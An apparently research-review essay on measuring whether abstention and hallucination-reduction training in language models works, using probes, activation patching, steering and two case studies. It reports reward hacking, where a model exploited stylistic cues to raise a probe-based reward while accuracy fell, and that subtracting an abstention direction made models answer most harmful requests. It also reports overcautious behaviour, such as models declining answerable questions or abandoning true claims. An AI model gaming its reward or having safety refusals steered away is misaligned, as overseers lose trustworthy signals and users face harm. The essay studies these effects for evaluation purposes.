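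A threshold can't explain answers that rank cases backward. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found such answers when asking base models whether negated statements were true, for example that a certain Indian city is not in China. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but the AUROC of the answers, converted from d′, was 0.71 for OLMo 2 7B and 0.27 for Apertus 1.5 8B. Apertus therefore tended to rate the false statements as more likely to be true than the true ones. Supervised fine-tuning raised these figures to 0.99 and about 1. Two other base models answered perfectly before fine-tuning.

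A probe fitted and tested on negated statements would have shown no change, because it was perfect from the start. When a probe was instead fitted on simple statements without "not" and tested on the negated ones, its AUROC rose after fine-tuning from 0.18 to 0.69 in OLMo 2 and from 0.16 to 0.98 in Apertus. Before fine-tuning, this probe's direction seems to have tracked whether a city and a country belong together and ignored the negation. A probe's score can therefore stay the same even when the model's representation of the question has changed.

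Training can also make a model's answers worse while the relevant information stays available. When Laubrock asked models whether German texts had a human or an AI author, post-training lowered the d′ of their answers by 0.34 on average. Probes that read the text's tokens lost little when moved between the original and post-trained models, at most 0.15 in d′ on average at any depth. Probes that read the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, lost an average of 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. A frozen probe for abstention could likewise keep working at the question's tokens but fail at the prompt's last token, so evaluators should test both positions.

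### Swapping activations between checkpoints

A probe can only show that activations correlate with something. To find out which activations affect the answer, Laubrock moved them from one checkpoint to another, a method known as activation patching:

1. Run one checkpoint on a prompt and store its activations after a chosen layer.
2. Run the other checkpoint on the same prompt, and replace its activations at selected tokens with the stored ones.
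3. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how far the answers move toward those of the first checkpoint.
4. Repeat with other tokens and layers, and in the opposite direction.

For the authorship question, swapping the checkpoints' activations at the text's tokens at layer 16 of 32 changed almost nothing. Swapping them at the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the cue to answer, transferred the whole difference between the checkpoints. By the middle of the network, training had mainly changed how the model used the text.

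The results for negated statements were more mixed. In OLMo 2, the fine-tuned model's activations at the statement's tokens transferred 82 percent of the improvement at layer 12 and none from layer 20 on. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so it doesn't depend on the task being in context when the model processes the statement. In Apertus, activations at the statement's tokens transferred at most 23 percent of the improvement, while those at the tokens after it transferred 96 percent at layer 10. The same kind of training improved OLMo 2's answers partly by changing how it encoded the statements, and improved Apertus's answers mostly by changing the processing that followed.

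A swap shows where the difference is at a given layer, but not necessarily where it arose, because activations at later tokens already contain information from earlier ones. Mixed models can also behave unlike either checkpoint. When the original Apertus received the fine-tuned model's activations for the tokens after the text, its d′ on textbook summaries fell to −0.48 at layer 12, although the unmixed models scored 0.43 and −0.04.

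To address Li and Gu's question, evaluators could insert the abstention-trained model's activations into the original model, first at the question's tokens and then at the tokens after it. Li and Gu did not run this test. Evaluators should measure how selective the refusals become as well as how many there are. If only the swap at the later tokens transfers the improvement, training probably changed how the model uses a signal it already had. For a reasoning model, both checkpoints would have to process the same written reasoning, or the swap would also carry over differences in the text.

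### Steering toward and away from abstention

Another causal test is steering, which Kazei used. Pushing activations along a direction can show that the direction influences the output rather than only correlating with it.

In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) used steering on math and code questions that break a formal rule, such as one asking for the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated these questions from matched valid ones before the model began to answer, with a mean AUROC of 0.939. The models still often gave ordinary answers, such as 0 for the cotangent.

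In Mistral-7B, adding the direction made the model treat valid questions as invalid 33 to 35 points more often than adding a random direction did. Subtracting it made the model treat impossible questions as invalid 38 to 44 points less often. Results were less consistent in the other three models, and neither adding nor subtracting the direction worked well on math in Qwen3-14B.

Du and Hu conclude that the models recognize impossibility but fail to use this information to refuse. The evidence is good for math and code. It is weaker for questions about a passage, where the direction separates questions the passage answers from those it doesn't. Adding the direction on answerable questions changed behavior by only 4 to 24 points. The effect of subtracting it on unanswerable ones could not be assessed, because the models already almost never abstained on them. The signal also concerns impossibility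 more than difficulty, since hard and easy problems were separable with an AUROC of only 0.61, so it is of little use for predicting which ordinary questions a model would get wrong.

Steering can also increase abstention regardless of what the model knows. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, combined directions for missing evidence, unsolvable problems and false premises into one. Steering with it made three models decline 88 to 93 percent of the TriviaQA questions they had answered before. Some of these responses contained false claims. The steered Llama model said there was no record of anyone who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, although Cleopatra did.

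Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. Under the same format, raising the stated confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 points.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing unknown facts. They built pairs of questions that differed in only one phrase, such as two questions about a novel's author, one naming a real novel and the other an invented one. They made similar pairs for ambiguous questions and harmful requests. In Qwen3-4B, directions from these pairs changed behavior more than directions from separately collected questions, but adding the directions from the pairs also increased abstention on answerable questions.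 An invented novel is also an easier case than a real one whose author the model cannot name, because the model may only need to detect that the title is unfamiliar.

The three directions overlapped slightly, with cosines of 0.09 to 0.19 between the most effective ones. Subtracting the direction for harmful requests led the model to name an actress for a film character that doesn't exist. Conversely, when Lim and colleagues subtracted their abstention direction, the models answered 72 to 100 percent of harmful requests.

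Studies disagree about how closely knowledge-based and safety-based refusals are related. Du and Hu found a cosine of only 0.087 between their direction and the one for refusing harmful requests, whereas *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a shared dominant direction. The results may be compatible, because Du and Hu looked for the recognition of a problem and the other study looked for the refusal itself. A model could detect different reasons to decline separately and still refuse through some of the same mechanisms. Evaluators should therefore check refusals of harmful requests after any abstention training. Li and Gu found that these refusals rose from 93.8 to 98.4 percent, but they tested only 64 requests.

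### Whether better use of old knowledge counts

There is a good case that a model has learned its limits if it makes better use of a signal it already had. Users are affected only by what a model does, so a signal that never changes its answers doesn't protect them. The original Qwen3-4B, for example, wrote that information was missing and then made up a price. Under a behavioral definition, a model knows its limits if it declines the right questions, so a higher d′ or Refusal Index is the improvement we want, whatever caused it inside the model.

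However, a model that only uses an old signal better also keeps that signal's mistakes. Laubrock demonstrated this by adding 1,994 correctly labeled authorship judgments of German news to the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2. On unseen news articles, the AUROC of the model's answers rose to about 1. On short chat messages it was only 0.34, although a probe fitted on the same model's activations still reached 0.82. The model's answers on the chats correlated with the scores of a news probe fitted on the original model (rank correlation 0.68), and that probe ranked the chats backward.

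Abstention training could fail in the same way, by teaching a model to act on a sign of uncertainty that misses its confident mistakes.

The behavioral definition seems sufficient for choosing between two finished models, provided that the test covers the questions users will ask. The source of the improvement matters for deciding how to train a model further, because if the model's refusals already reflect nearly all the information its activations contain about its errors, teaching it to act on that information can't help much more.

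One way to estimate how much refusals could improve without new self-knowledge is to compare them with a probe on the original model, using the same questions and gold labels. Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.80, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.19 if its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes. In the earlier 1,000-question example, the refusals had a d′ of 0.71 before training. Training could raise this to 1.1 entirely through better use of what the probe already detects, but an increase to 1.53 would require either new self-knowledge or information in the original activations that the probe missed. A stronger probe on the original model would help distinguish between these two explanations.

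## Two training runs examined with these tests

Published reports of training runs usually include only some of these tests, but readers can often work out others from the figures in the appendices. Two examples are *Features as Rewards*, in which the interpretability company Goodfire used probe scores as a reward, and CASAL, in which Meta trained directly on activations.

### Rewarding corrections with probes

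Prasad and colleagues wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT to withdraw or repair false claims in its own long answers. They collected its answers to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted nearly 5 million checkable claims and checked each one twice with a web search. The researchers treated claims with conflicting verdicts as undecided. About 23 percent of all claims were unsupported.

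They fitted four probes to the original model's activations. These are not linear probes but small attention networks that combine activations from many tokens. One finds claims, and another estimates whether a claim is false. The other two grade the model's response to a flagged claim, one for corrections and one for retractions. Training worked like this:

1. The model writes an answer, and the first two probes flag claims with a score of at least 0.7 for being false.
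2. A separate prompt tells the model that a claim looks doubtful and asks it to maintain, correct or retract it. The model writes 32 responses.
3. A frozen copy of the original model processes each response, and the matching probe turns the copy's activations into a reward.
4. Training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely.

The frozen copy only processes text that the model in training has written, as *Drop the Act* (2026) explains for a later experiment with the same design. The copy's weights never change, so the same text always gets the same score. If the probe read the activations of the model in training, the score could drift upward even if the text stayed the same. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which used a probe to reward a model for writing useful training tasks, also froze its copy for this reason.

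Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model doesn't stop the model in training from writing text that scores well without being true. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) describes a correctness probe that had an AUROC of 0.98 on a small model's arithmetic solutions. When the probe's score became the reward, the model's accuracy fell by 25 points, because the model exploited stylistic features that had accompanied right answers in the probe's training data. That probe read the activations of the model in training, but a probe on a frozen copy could have rewarded the same style.

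Yeung and Ramaswamy avoided the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by an exact check of the answer. Prasad and colleagues had no such check during training. They used the original Gemma to judge whether responses were readable and specific, and withheld the reward from those that weren't. But a false correction can be readable and specific, and if the original model is very confident in it, the probe may well give it a high score.

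### Where the 58 percent comes from

On 999 held-out questions, the complete system reduced false claims by 58 percent. These are averages over three training runs:

| System | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model by itself | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, after subtracting repaired claims | 7.4 | 58% |

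Only the first 10 points come from the model by itself. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into the text, which seems to make the model write more carefully afterward and become less likely to build on an earlier error. The last 13 come from claims the model successfully corrected or retracted, minus the true claims it wrongly gave up.

Prasad and colleagues report that, even without training, inserting corrections reduced the original model's false claims by about 25 percent, and successful repairs brought the total reduction to 31 percent. The reduction was about 57 percent for the trained model under the same conditions, with one attempt at each correction instead of the best of 32. Training therefore accounts for roughly 26 percentage points of the improvement, and the monitoring system for most of the rest.

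The trained model didn't achieve its 10 percent reduction by making fewer claims. It averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. With corrections inserted, the average fell to 59.1, but 7 percent fewer claims can explain only a small part of a 45 percent reduction. Gemini compared the two models' answers for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, and preferred the trained model's in 508 of 999 cases, which gives no sign that the answers became vaguer. The model could still have chosen safer facts to write about, which can't be detected by counting claims.

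Corrections are better evidence than retractions that the model used its own knowledge. With one attempt per claim, the share of detected false claims that it replaced with correct information rose from 4 to 17 percent. The reward contained no facts, so the model probably knew many of these answers already. Retractions don't require such knowledge, because about 88 percent of the flagged claims were false and a model that retracted every one would usually be right.

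The trained model came close to doing this. Before training, it maintained 37 percent of the true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged. Afterward, it gave up nearly all of them. Training never rewarded the model for maintaining a claim, so it had no incentive to defend the true ones. The 58 percent figure fairly counts each of these mistakes as a new false claim. But the probe selects which claims to doubt, so the system's success is little evidence of whether the model can select them itself.

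### Whether the probes still work on the trained model

Before training, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. Prasad and colleagues then applied it to the trained model's activations without changing the threshold. It caught 61 percent of the false claims, and 88 percent of the claims it flagged were false. The same rates for the original model, calculated from figures in their appendix, were 62 percent and about 90 percent. This is good evidence that the frozen probe still worked and that its threshold still suited the model.

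The result was weaker when corrections were inserted into the text. The probe then caught 56 percent of the trained model's false claims, compared with 62 percent of the original model's in the same setup. The activations may have shifted, or the corrections may have prevented the obvious errors and left the subtle ones. A refitted probe would help distinguish these explanations.

The two reward probes were at greater risk because training optimized their scores. To test them, Prasad and colleagues had the trained model write 32 responses to each flagged claim. They took a majority vote on whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim, then used a reward probe to choose the best response that took the winning action. The system successfully corrected or retracted about 55 percent of the detected false claims, whether the probe read the original model's activations or the trained model's.

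They conclude that the probes still ranked responses the same way, but this test isn't very sensitive. A single response from the trained model already succeeded 52 percent of the time, so even a useless probe would probably have lowered the success rate by only a few points. Before training, choosing among 32 responses had raised the success rate from 17 to 31 percent, partly because of the vote. The gain may have shrunk because the model had learned to write responses the probe scores highly, or because the probe could no longer tell good responses from bad ones.

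The reward probes' AUROC on freshly graded responses from the trained model would help settle this. Their AUROC before training can't replace it, because *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* found that a probe's accuracy and calibration were not enough to predict whether training on its score would succeed.

### One grader for the labels and the results

Gemini graded the final results with the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' labels. Checking each claim twice removes some random errors, but not mistakes that Gemini makes both times. Prasad and colleagues also checked more than 500 random examples by hand and repeated the web searches, but they don't report an agreement rate.

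Gemini's grading errors matter more for some results than for others. The 10 percent reduction amounts to 1.8 false claims in an answer with about 63 claims, so it would disappear if Gemini wrongly accepted another 3 percent of the trained model's claims. However, the reward scored only the responses to flagged claims, not the claims counted here, so the model had little reason to learn how to fool the grader about them. The full reduction of about ten claims per answer is too large for small grading errors to explain. The repairs are the most doubtful part, because training directly rewarded responses that resembled those Gemini had approved.

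A different grader would make the test stronger, but using Gemini is still better than judging the result with the reward probe. *Drop the Act*, which trains models not to write reasoning just for show, reports a measure of such reasoning based on the same frozen probe that guided training.

The test questions were new, but they all concerned biography, medicine, law or citations, and the training set included thousands of questions on these topics. The results therefore don't show whether the method works on unfamiliar subjects.

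### How CASAL trains on activations

Yang and colleagues first sampled ten answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared them with reference answers. They labeled a question known if at least seven answers were right and unknown if at least seven were wrong. They dropped the questions in between, about 8 percent of the TriviaQA questions collected from the web.

A refusal doesn't contain the right answer, so it presumably counted as wrong. The original model already declined about half of the TriviaQA questions labeled unknown, so some of those labels may reflect its reluctance to answer rather than a lack of knowledge.

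Next, they recorded the activations after layer 16 at the last token of each question. Let m_k be the average activation for known questions and m_u the average for unknown ones. For a question with activation a, the training target is:

- known question: t = a + 4(m_k − m_u)
- unknown question: t = a + 4(m_u − m_k)

The targets push the two groups apart, each by four times the original distance between their averages. If training reached the targets exactly, the averages would be nine times as far apart as before.

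Finally, they trained part of layer 16 to produce these targets and left the rest of the model unchanged. The only loss is the average squared distance between the layer's output and the target for known questions, plus the same average for unknown ones. Changing one layer can change the model's replies because the push toward "unknown" makes the model more likely to decline.

### Why wider separation is weak evidence

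Yang and colleagues report that this reduced hallucinations by about 30 to 40 percent on several sets of short questions. They also used the silhouette score to measure how far apart the known and unknown activations were. The score compares each activation's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other group, and ranges from −1 to 1. As training progressed, the score rose and hallucinations fell, and a curve fitted to the two had an R² of 0.945.

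The close fit between separation and refusals is unsurprising, since both changed steadily during the same training. The loss directly increases the separation, and the push toward "unknown" directly increases refusals. The fit therefore shows that the push affects behavior, but not that training pushes the right questions toward "unknown".

The silhouette score can rise even when the model is no better at telling the two groups apart. In the earlier example, scores for right and wrong answers average +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1. If training moves positive scores far up and negative scores far down without changing their order, the AUROC stays at 0.92 and 16 percent of each group is still on the wrong side of zero. But the silhouette score rises from about 0.39 to about 0.55.

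Yang and colleagues found that CASAL separated the model's activations most clearly, but ordinary fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning reduced hallucinations almost as much. On held-out PopQA questions, the model trained with CASAL attempted 23.4 percent of the unknown ones, while those trained with the other methods attempted 24.0 to 24.9 percent. A model can evidently learn to decline unknown questions without separating its activations as widely.

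### What the held-out questions show

Refusals on new questions are stronger evidence because the loss doesn't determine them directly. Yang and colleagues trained on TriviaQA questions drawn from Wikipedia and tested on those drawn from the web. They also trained on one group of PopQA questions and tested on another. These are the results, with d′ based on refusals of unknown and known questions:

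| | TriviaQA, original | TriviaQA, trained | PopQA, original | PopQA, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown questions declined | 49.3% | 67.6% | 25.7% | 76.6% |
| Known questions declined | 7.9% | 11.7% | 18.2% | 19.1% |
| Known questions answered correctly | 95.8% | 90.1% | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.65 | 0.25 | 1.60 |

On PopQA, the model became much more selective. A general increase in caution can't explain this, because refusals of known questions barely rose. On TriviaQA, d′ rose by 0.26, with an uncertainty of about 0.18 if we treat the paper's error margins as standard errors, so the gain could be due to chance. The other three methods had a d′ of 1.35 to 1.41 on TriviaQA, so they seem only to have moved the threshold for refusing.

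Refusals improved, but accuracy on known questions fell by 5.7 points on TriviaQA and 6.8 on PopQA. In another comparison in the paper, CASAL's accuracy on known TriviaQA questions was 95.3 percent, almost the same as before training, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The scoring rule is also crude. Yang and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a list, such as "do not have information" or "difficult to". They count any other reply to an unknown question as a hallucination, even if it is correct. On known PopQA questions, the original model's refusals and correct answers add up to 109 percent, so at least 9 percent of its replies were counted as both.

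The rule can also hide false statements. When asked about the mother of Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours, the trained model once replied that it had no information about him, then described a Duke of Nemours who lived from 1868 to 1926. The real prince was born in 1814. The rule counts this reply as a refusal because of its opening phrase.

The model may also have learned which types of question to decline. Excluding questions that counted as neither known nor unknown, the original model knew the answers to 82 percent of PopQA's questions about capitals and 6 percent of those about places of birth. Across the whole dataset, a score based only on the type of question would separate known from unknown questions with an AUROC of 0.71. Comparing refusals within each type would show how much of the gain remains.

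A test on a different dataset, EntityQA, should provide better evidence, but its baseline is unreliable. The paper reports that the share of unknown questions the model attempted fell from 50.74 to 11.72 percent. However, the baselines for this share and for accuracy on known questions (95.82 percent) are identical to those for TriviaQA, and elsewhere the paper gives the original model's accuracy on EntityQA as 88.59 percent.

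Even with a better baseline, these tests would compare the trained model's refusals with labels from the original model, because Yang and colleagues did not force the trained model to answer the questions it declined. Outdated labels are probably less of a problem here than after ordinary fine-tuning, because CASAL doesn't train on the answers. But the model's answers did change, since its accuracy on known questions fell.

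### What a refitted probe could add

Neither paper compares a frozen probe with a refitted one. For CASAL, the results would depend on the layer probed. A frozen probe after layer 16 would probably show a large gap between known and unknown questions, because the loss pushes activations along almost the same direction that the probe measures. A refitted probe there could also score higher because training separated the two groups.

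Training changed nothing before layer 16, so the activations for a given question up to that point are identical in the original and trained models. The trained layer can combine the information in these activations better, but it can't add information about the question. A small neural network fitted to these activations would therefore give a useful estimate of how selective CASAL's refusals could become.

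*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used a probe to discourage a model from looking at a forbidden file during arithmetic puzzles. Every ten updates, it compared this original probe, kept frozen, with a refitted one. The refitted probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint, even where the original had become less reliable.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, the threshold was the main problem. The frozen probe gave a positive score to problems whose answers the model could derive. In ten runs where the model's behavior collapsed, unsolvable problems also averaged positive scores, between 2 and 13, but solvable ones averaged 22 to 27. In six similar runs that began with a less accurate probe, the AUROC was still 0.895 to 0.953.

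This table compares the two runs against the tests:

| Test | *Features as Rewards* | CASAL |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh grades on held-out questions | Run, on familiar topics | Run, but phrase matching decides what counts as a hallucination |
| Independent grading | Over 500 manual checks, with no agreement rate | Reference answers for accuracy, but no independent check of refusals |
| Frozen probe | Run at one threshold, where detection barely changed without inserted corrections | Missing |
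| AUROC or calibration after training | Missing | Missing |
| Refitted probe | Missing | Missing |
| Baseline using only the text or topic | Missing | Missing |
| Signs of excessive caution | Same number of claims, but the model gave up nearly all wrongly flagged true claims | Few extra refusals on known questions, but lower accuracy |
| Forced answers to declined questions | Missing, though the method doesn't train the model to decline questions | Missing |
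| Selectivity of refusals | Not measured for the model without the probe | Clear gain on PopQA and an uncertain one on TriviaQA, calculated from the published rates |
| Separate results for confident mistakes | Missing | Missing |
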